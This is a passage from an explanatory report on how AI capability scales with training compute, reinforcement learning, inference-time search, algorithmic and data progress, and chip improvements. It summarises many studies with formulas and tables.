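The slope of that line shows how much capability rises with compute, and it is quite uncertain. So that better methods would not distort the estimate, Ho and colleagues measured the slope within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models built by the same recipe. Ten times as much compute added 0.41 units in the first family, 0.46 in the second and 0.28 in the third. Going from GPT-4's score of 1.60 to GPT-5's 2.65 through compute alone would take about 190 times as much compute at the steepest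 slope and about 6,300 times as much at the shallowest.

A single number also doesn't capture differences between skills. Anthropic's Claude models scored higher than their overall capability would predict on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involved images. Skills improve at different rates even with the same training recipe. Across the 255 models in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), performance gaps between academic subjects narrowed as compute grew, while gaps between regional dialects of English changed according to how many people speak each dialect.

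Developers also get different results from the same compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore uses about 7,000 evaluations to estimate the upper edge of the scores at each level of pretraining compute. This upper edge is a better guide to what a given amount of compute makes possible, but it is less useful for predicting what one developer will achieve.

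### Whether abilities appear abruptly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that many abilities are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps can come from the way researchers score the tests, which can make steady improvement look sudden. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, a model that gets each token right 50 percent of the time succeeds on about 0.1 percent of tries. At 90 percent per token it succeeds on about 35 percent of tries, and at 99 percent per token, on about 90 percent.

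Delphi's results fit this explanation. Below about 10²¹ FLOP, its models score near chance on the benchmarks, but the probability they give to the right answers improves smoothly with compute. The Marin Community predicts benchmark results by extrapolating that probability and converting it to a score. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a different method for benchmarks on which small models score zero. The researchers give small models hints of varying strength, fit one curve to compute and hint strength together, and use it to predict how a larger model would score with no hint.

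But some jumps seem to be real changes inside the model. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size may or may not gain an ability, depending on the random numbers that training starts from. The researchers also made some abilities appear early by altering a few *attention heads*, the parts of a model that look up information in earlier text. The choice of scoring rule wouldn't explain either result.

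The quantization model allows for both findings, because thousands of small jumps at different times add up to a smooth average. The smooth curve is useful for forecasting that average, but much less so for forecasting one particular ability, especially a dangerous one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that tests of smaller models give limited assurance about larger ones. If chance determines which of two identical runs gains an ability, there is no single amount of compute at which it appears.

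### From benchmarks to real work

A scaling law predicts a measure, such as loss or a benchmark score, that researchers have already recorded on smaller models. Nobody knows what loss or score a model would need to run a laboratory or do an engineer's job, so a scaling law cannot predict how much compute such a model would require. Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks often lack realism and cover only a small part of economically useful work.

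The closest they come to a practical scale is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. The evaluator METR measures it mostly on software tasks. Ho and colleagues found that it grows exponentially with their capability score:

time horizon ∝ e^(3.69 × capability)

Combining this with the Llama slopes gives a rough estimate of the training compute needed for longer tasks. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month of 167 hours requires capability to rise by about 1.4 units. With methods held fixed, that would take about 1,000 times as much training compute at the steepest slope and 100,000 times as much at the shallowest. Even this wide range assumes that both relationships continue far beyond the models they are based on, and that only training compute changes. Since late 2024, many of the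 gains have come from models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning and use more compute on each answer, and a pretraining curve doesn't include those gains.

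## What reinforcement learning and search at run time add

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as solving mathematics problems with known answers or writing code that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task several times, and a program rewards the successful attempts. Models trained this way tend to write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they also use more computation each time they run.

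### How much a reward can teach

In pretraining, a model predicts each token and then learns which token actually came next. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), by the philosopher Toby Ord, contrasts this with learning from rewards. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so an untrained model can learn at most that much from each token. Once the model can predict most of the text, only about 3 bits per token are left to learn. In reinforcement learning, a model may write 10,000 tokens of reasoning and then be told only whether its answer is right or wrong, which is at most 1 bit of information. Ord guesses that one attempt at a task that takes a skilled person an hour or two uses a million tokens.

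For a model with 100 billion active parameters, pretraining takes 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. Reinforcement learning takes about 8 × 10¹¹, because the model has to generate each token before training on it.

| | Information | FLOP | Bits per FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, one token | 3 bits | 6 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁻¹² |
| One attempt of 10,000 tokens | at most 1 bit | 8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One attempt of a million tokens | at most 1 bit | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ |

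By these figures, pretraining provides 40,000 times as much information per FLOP as the shorter attempts and 4 million times as much as the longer ones.

Even 1 bit is optimistic, as an essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast points out, because a reward is informative only if the result was in doubt. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, then on average:

bits per reward = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

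This is 1 bit when *p* is 50 percent, 0.08 bits at 1 percent and 0.0002 bits at one in 100,000. Showing the model the right answer would teach it −log₂ *p* bits, or 6.6 bits when *p* is 1 percent. A model that almost always fails therefore learns almost nothing from rewards, which is why developers pretrain it first. The same relationship helps explain why programs have learned so well by playing against themselves, because an equally strong opponent keeps the chance of winning near 50 percent.

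Ord acknowledges that these are limits on what a model could learn, and that some bits are more useful than others. Much of the information in web text, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment, is of little use, while success at a task is nearly always relevant. Graders can also give partial credit. Published text seldom records how its author noticed and fixed mistakes, but a model can learn to do this from its own attempts.

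The argument also doesn't show that returns to reinforcement learning diminish faster than returns to pretraining. If rewards were always 40,000 times less informative, reaching a given level would take 40,000 times as much compute, but each further tenfold increase would help as much as before. Returns would diminish faster only if the information per FLOP kept falling during training, which may happen, since harder tasks usually need longer attempts.

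Ord explains the success of reinforcement learning by proposing that it teaches narrow skills very well but adds little breadth. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. So skills learned from rewards can transfer, but not reliably.

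### How performance rises with reinforcement learning compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the first large systematic study of the question. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems, making 16 attempts at each problem in a batch. Every 100 steps they measured its pass rate *R* on 1,000 other problems. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

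*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) ÷ (1 + (*M*/*C*)^*B*)

*R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *C* is the reinforcement learning compute and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. If *B* is 2, close to some of the fitted values, the model has made 90 percent of its possible gain when *C* reaches 3*M* and 99 percent when it reaches 10*M*. After that, more compute adds almost nothing unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

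Several changes raised the ceiling. The software that generates the attempts and the software that learns from them calculate slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch, which raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent in one early version of the method. Allowing longer attempts slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using one-sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Other choices, such as how to average over attempts, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

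Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. If the chips ran at 20 percent of a peak of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is a guess, the whole run took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, somewhat less than training GPT-3.

Predicting performance at only twice the compute is a modest test, and the S-curve doesn't always pass it. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of two runs, with compute on a logarithmic scale. The two fits were often nearly indistinguishable. When the runs continued to step 350, the one trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A run's ceiling may therefore be hard to estimate from its early steps.

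In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) extrapolated further, but for small networks playing two video games. They rated the networks like chess players, by comparing two networks' scores on the same levels. Ratings rose by 241 points in one game and 224 in the other for every tenfold increase in compute. On the usual chess scale, the network with ten times as much compute would do better on about four levels in five. These trends accurately predicted results for runs with up to 100 times as much compute. In one game, though, the best network size did not grow steadily with compute, and the researchers doubt that every task has a scaling law of this kind.

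Developers also have to divide their compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and neither is a good substitute for the other. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess models of up to a billion parameters, which were pretrained on human games and then trained on puzzles with reinforcement learning. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those pretrained on more games improved faster. The best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from about 20 to 28 percent as total compute grew. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics also gained more from reinforcement learning after longer pretraining.

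Within reinforcement learning, the best number of attempts at each problem also rises with compute, up to a point. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study this in *IsoCompute Playbook*. In one set of experiments, the best number stopped rising at 512, although they tested numbers up to 2,048. On hard problems, the extra attempts helped because they found rare successes for the model to learn from.

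### Whether rewards teach new abilities

Cheng, Huang and colleagues often found that, after reinforcement learning, models solved more mathematics problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. The models seemed to have become better at the strategies they used most and to have stopped using others that occasionally worked. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct strategies in a model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

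There were exceptions, especially on tasks where the original model rarely succeeded. On a planning task called BoxNet, the Qwen model's success rate rose from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024 attempts. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning sometimes brought out correct moves that the model had given less than a 5 percent chance, though on hard puzzles it also reinforced wrong moves.

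Much of the gain therefore comes from making the model succeed often on problems it previously solved only rarely. The original model could get some of the same successes without the extra training if it were run many times on each problem, but this would take much more computation per answer.

### Trying many times

A model can use more computation on a single question by reasoning for longer, which lets it check its work and change course, or by making many separate attempts. A program can also carry out a *tree search*, as game-playing programs do, by examining possible moves, then the replies to them, and spending most of its time on the promising sequences of moves.

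The benefit of separate attempts is the easiest to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

This is useful only if something can recognise the right answer. A proof checker can do that for a formal proof, and tests can do it fairly well for a program. Suppose instead that the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. However many attempts the model makes, the chance that this answer is right can't exceed:

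*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| | 1 attempt | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One problem, *p* = 1%, perfect checker | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| The same problem, checker accepts 5% of wrong answers | 1% | 8% | 17% | 17% |
| Many problems, *p* = 10% for each, perfect checker | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Many problems, *p* = 10% on average but widely spread, perfect checker | 10% | 26% | 41% | 53% |

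If the checker accepts 5 percent of wrong answers (*f* = 5 percent), the success rate levels off at 17 percent, because wrong answers are so much more common than right ones. Reducing *f* to 0.1 percent would raise the limit to 91 percent. When right answers are rare, a better checker can therefore raise the success rate more than any number of extra attempts.

Without a checker, the user can take the most common answer from many attempts. Voting this way makes a model more reliable on questions it already tends to get right, but it can't pick out a rare correct answer. If the model gives the right answer 30 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 40 percent of the time, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong.

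The last row of the table shows why a benchmark's average success rate can be misleading. Most of its problems are very hard and a few are easy, so further attempts mostly repeat successes on the easy ones. Applying the formula to the average alone therefore gives predictions that are too high, so *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* models the spread with a beta distribution, as the example in the table does.

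### Exchanging training compute for inference compute

If more computation at run time improves the answers, a developer can train less and search more. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks and varied the size of the tree search they used when playing. Each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in search, until there was no search left to remove. Jones was surprised that one could replace the other so easily, and suggests this is because search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

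In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute in different kinds of AI. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can cut compute by about a factor of ten. Cutting training compute that much took 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

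Newer data for language models give a similar rate. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compared how many tokens different models needed to score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many, although the paper reports the ratio as 10^1.4, or 25. The ratio in FLOP is probably lower, since models with less training compute are often smaller and need less computation per token.

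Using more tokens at run time can make up for less training compute only up to a point. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising beyond a certain number of tokens in every period studied, and that models with more training compute did better at any number of tokens. The gain from extra tokens also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as the smaller gpt-oss-20b. On a scientific programming benchmark, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token, but on one test of AI agents the smaller model gained more.

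### Reinforcement learning or longer answers

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares reinforcement learning compute with inference compute, using charts that OpenAI published for o1, its first reasoning model. On problems from a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that matching the effect of 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

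The early gains nevertheless required little extra compute, because reinforcement learning started out so small. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9 percent. Once it equals pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord therefore expected these low-compute gains to end soon after late 2025, leaving longer answers, which take more compute to produce, as the main way to turn compute into capability.

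Ord also estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. The estimate assumes that 100 times as much pretraining gives the same gain as 1,000 times as much inference, a figure that Ord attributes partly to Jones. Jones's actual rate gives 225 times (15 × 15) as much inference, which would reduce the million to about 50,000. That would still be far too much for a developer already using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

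Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that Ord's slopes come from a few points on a company's charts, and that a better training recipe can change them. For example, the score rose more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with a standard method. It adds that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. Ruiloba Portilla's data also suggest that longer answers aren't the only way left to improve, since newer models have kept getting higher scores from the same number of tokens. But those gains combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and better data, so they don't show how well reinforcement learning alone scales.

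### Paying at every use

A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning and repeated attempts add to the cost of every answer. Suppose that a model takes *T* FLOP to train and would use *U* FLOP to answer all its users' questions over its lifetime. At Jones's exchange rate, training with a tenth of the compute changes the total:

from *T* + *U* to *T*/10 + 15*U*

The second total is smaller only if *U* is less than about 6 percent of *T*. For a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, that is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 10,000 tokens per answer, each answer takes 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the limit is about 32 billion answers. A billion people asking one question a day would pass that limit in about a month, and from then on the larger training run would have used less computation in total.

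For a single hard problem, searching takes less computation than training a larger model. A thousand attempts of that length take 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a tiny fraction of what the larger training run would add. The computation needed for a given capability therefore depends on how often people will use it and whether they can check the answers.

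## How fast better algorithms and data reduce the requirement

The training compute needed for a given capability falls over time because developers find better algorithms and data. This is called *algorithmic progress*, which is a little misleading because the term also covers better data. On a graph of capability against training compute, it shifts the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the algorithmic gain counted in effective compute.

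### Two ways to estimate the rate

The simpler method is to choose a fixed level of capability, find each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and draw a line through them. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that matching AlexNet took 44 times less compute by 2019, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study of image models found a factor of 2.5 a year. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses that study as a baseline.

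The other method is to fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once. Ho and colleagues, who built the capability scale that joins 38 benchmarks, assume that:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

*k* measures how much compute improves capability, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. *k* averages 0.168 across the three Llama families. Ho and colleagues calculated *b* for the best models of each period and found that *b* rises by 0.297 a year. Getting the same yearly gain in capability from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times as much compute, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of about 6 a year.

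Small errors in *k* change the result a lot because *k* is in the exponent. The steepest Llama slope gives a factor of 4 a year, the shallowest gives 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 to 50. The yearly rise in *b* is more stable, between 0.26 and 0.40 units for the same three families, so a safer estimate is that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year with training compute held fixed. The best models have improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so on this estimate a little over half of that came from better methods.

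An earlier statistical study, published by Anson Ho and others in 2024, became the standard reference. It covered language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 a year, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. The study assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, but Parker Whitfill has pointed out that developers with more compute tend to have better methods, and that correcting for this could make the estimated rate of decline as much as nine times slower.

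### Catching up with a known capability

The highest estimates come from fitting trend lines to data on recent models. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, an analysis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did this for models from 2023 to 2025, combining Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with an index of ten benchmarks and fitting a separate line for each threshold on the index. On the median line, the compute needed to reach a threshold falls by a factor of 16 a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, gives a factor of 57, which the title rounds to 60.

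The individual lines range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 30,000 a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3, the first model to pass its threshold. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the same threshold about a week later with much less compute, a difference too large to come from a week's improvement in training methods. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another model that critics thought wasteful, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Scher's overall estimate is a factor of 20, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

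One comparison makes the median plausible. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B beat its older Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months, with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the requirement would fall by a factor of 40 a year. But the newer model also reasons at length before it answers, so inference compute replaces some of the training compute. Newer models may also be more closely tuned to the benchmarks.

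Another reason catching up is easier than leading is that a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which is called *distillation*. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original BERT model's performance with only 3 percent as much training compute. Distillation looks like an enormous gain in efficiency because the usual accounting leaves out the compute that produced the larger model. It helps others reach a capability that already exists, but doesn't by itself let a developer at the frontier go further with the same compute.

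Ho and colleagues therefore left out models they knew to be distilled. Scher kept them, reasoning that existing models will in practice help train later ones. Both choices make sense, because Scher wants to know how soon others can copy a capability, while Ho and colleagues want to know what better methods add to a given training run.

Distillation may also explain much of the fall in the price of using AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used historical prices to calculate the cost of running each model on a set of benchmarks. For the same score, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at models that any company may host. They then divided by the fall in hardware prices, which left a factor of about 3 a year. Prices fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. On a science benchmark,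 they fell by a factor of 31 a year for the top group of scores and 1.7 for the bottom group. These figures are about inference compute, so they aren't direct evidence about training.

### The falling cost of GPT-2

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019, when GPT-2 was released, and 2026. That is a factor of about 2.5 a year.

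A similar comparison shows how much such a figure depends on what it includes. Andrej Karpathy's small open model nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000, or 600 times as much. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, guesses that the saving breaks down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

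Only the second and fourth factors reduce the number of FLOP. Together they reduce it by a factor of 40, or 1.7 per year. Byrnes stresses that these are rough guesses from a non-expert, but the distinction between factors that reduce FLOP and those that don't matters for anyone who multiplies the factors of effective compute together.

Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60 to 40 percent because the larger network is harder to run. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60 percent. If the company counts this recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at 60 percent utilisation, it has counted the same improvement twice. Byrnes suspects that such double counting partly explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rate of algorithmic progress of about 4-fold a year in 2025.

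| Estimate | What it covers | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.7 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image models | 2.5 |
| Anson Ho and others, 2024 | Pretraining of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 3 (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks, mostly pretraining | 6 (1 to 50) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time to GPT-2's loss, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 |
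| Gundlach and colleagues, on prices | Inference, after removing hardware and competition | 3 |
| Scher | Catching up with known capabilities, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 |

In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho reviewed estimates of this kind and guessed that the rate for all training, including reinforcement learning, is a factor of around 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. That is faster than Cotra assumed in 2020. Ho calls the evidence shoddy, but guessed high partly because most estimates barely capture the gains from training models to reason.

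Ho also noticed that a tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to reconcile with what developers changed. At that rate, methods would have become about a million times more efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024. Yet the two models have fairly similar designs. Either the rate is too high, or most of the gain came from something other than a series of new algorithms.

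### Gains that grow with the size of the run

To look for the missing gains, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Moving one normalisation step to a different place cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.9, and so did a better rule for updating the parameters. A newer activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) saved 17 percent, and newer schedules for the size of the learning steps saved less than 5 percent.

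The gains also overlapped. If their separate effects multiplied, four of the changes would have reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.4, but reversing all four at once increased it by a factor of only 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it would probably run worse than in the original Model T. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates the importance of each.

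The researchers found a much larger effect when they compared transformers with LSTMs, the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

A gain grows like this when the two curves have different slopes. If the reducible loss falls as *C*^(−*a*) for the old design and as *C*^(−*b*) for the new one, with *b* larger than *a*, then:

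gain ∝ *C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

Between the two measurements, the transformer's advantage grows by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would be roughly 14,000. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate from curves fitted to all the runs, include a factor of 2 for mixtures of experts, and get 21,400 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Two changes make up nearly all of that total. Switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 846. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split of compute between parameters and tokens to the Chinchilla ratio accounts for a factor of almost 10, which Gundlach and colleagues calculated from the published scaling laws. Everything else they included comes to a factor of about 2.5.

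The annual rate of improvement therefore depends on the baseline. A series of ever-larger transformers becomes 63 percent more efficient every year when compared with an LSTM, even if nobody changes the design, but doesn't improve at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. Part of the measured progress may come from the 2017 invention of the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale, and that part would stop if training runs stopped growing. Small developers have also gained less. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the frontier.

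The headline figure's weak point is that it extends the trend about six orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM runs, which stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. A revised version of the analysis gives a total gain of 3,360 by 2023, about half of the original 6,930. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent can move that total to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860.

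Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a design can change the slope. A study of speech models also found a steeper curve for transformers than for LSTMs, but a study that included models mixing the two designs found little difference. Epoch AI notes in its newsletter that models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which growing returns to scale can't easily explain.

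Gains in theoretical computer science can also depend on the size of the problem. Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that in October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. According to Andreas Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...*, the company proved a month later that, in a standard mathematical model of computation, about *n*√(log *n*) operations are enough for *n* data points, where the usual method takes about *n* log *n*. This result is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes how the work grows as *n* becomes very large and ignores constant factors, so it doesn't by itself reduce anyone's computing bill. For a million points, log₂ *n* is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the new method would save at most a factor of 4.5 if the constants were equal, and would be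 slower if its constant were five times as large.

### How much comes from better data

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is better data. Developers trained early language models on loosely filtered web pages. They now filter text heavily, choose the mixture carefully, pay experts to write examples and have existing models generate more. The money involved suggests that this matters. Surge AI, which supplies such data, had more than a billion dollars in revenue in 2025.

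Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured how much newer text and newer model recipes each reduce the compute required. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute required by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

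If these two gains were independent, together they would cut the compute required by a factor of 44. But changing both together cut it by a factor of only 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years. Patel and Han describe the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. The two effects can add in this way even when the savings in compute overlap.

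The small gain from recipes agrees with the other evidence on transformers. Gundlach and colleagues found a factor of about 2.5 from everything except their two large changes. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer itself and its basic settings, better learning algorithms have reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018. None of these figures fully counts changes that make larger runs possible. A large model can become unstable during training or run out of memory, and much of the research on model design has gone into preventing these problems. This work may be essential for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP even if it saves no computation in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP.

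The large gain from better data is harder to achieve in frontier models. A small model can learn only a limited amount, so it benefits from carefully chosen text. A very large model may do better with more text of lower average quality, because strict filtering would leave so little that it would have to be repeated many times in training. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger comparison, using 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, in which the best dataset reportedly reduced the computation needed by a factor of 10, but most common web datasets differed by at most a factor of 3. The measured gain also depends on the benchmark. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers and computer code, did worse in Patel and Han's tests than the older web text, probably because the tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

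Better filtering and the 2017 change of design won't necessarily keep producing gains at the same rate. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web crawl, and the gains from selecting more carefully are limited. They didn't test synthetic text or examples written by experts, which developers now rely on more. Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more again, through reinforcement learning, more efficient attention and a new optimiser called Muon. Most of these changes are too recent to be reflected in the long-run estimates.

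## How far chips can still improve

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a developer needs, and better chips make each operation cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year after inflation, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then began roughly doubling every year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since the early 2010s, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, or 32 percent growth a year.

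The 49 percent figure measures speed as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured speed. But the figure depends on who is buying, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay little more than the cost of making them, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. In late 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Lower margins could therefore provide a one-time improvement in price-performance without better technology.

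Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that leading chips' FLOP per joule doubles about every two years.

### Where the gains came from

In 2023 Bill Dally, who leads Nvidia's research division, said that a single chip had become 1,000 times faster at running AI models in ten years, as Nvidia's *Heeding Huang’s Law* reports. Slides from the National Academies extend the comparison to about 5,000-fold over twelve years and divide up the gain:

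| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 |
| Smaller transistors | 3 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |
| Larger chips | 2 |

Shorter numbers help so much because a simple multiplier circuit combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Two 16-bit numbers have 256 pairs of bits to combine, and two 4-bit numbers have 16. Shortening numbers further would gain little, since a 4-bit number can take only 16 values and a 2-bit number only four.

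The next factor comes from *matrix units*, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers with one instruction. A chip uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction as well as to do the arithmetic. According to slides from the 2021 MLSys conference, a simple multiply-add uses 1.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for arithmetic and 30 for this overhead. A matrix instruction uses 110 picojoules for arithmetic and only 24 for overhead, so removing the remaining overhead would save less than a fifth of its energy.

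Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) describe in *AWS Challenger* how Nvidia added matrix units in 2017 and has since added dedicated hardware to keep them busy by moving blocks of data and holding partial sums. There may be more to gain from removing circuits that AI doesn't need. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that an H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs per clock cycle, while a bare multiplier needs about 4,800. Even if only a third of the transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times as many as the multiplication requires. Some of the extra transistors make the chip programmable, so removing them would limit what it can run.

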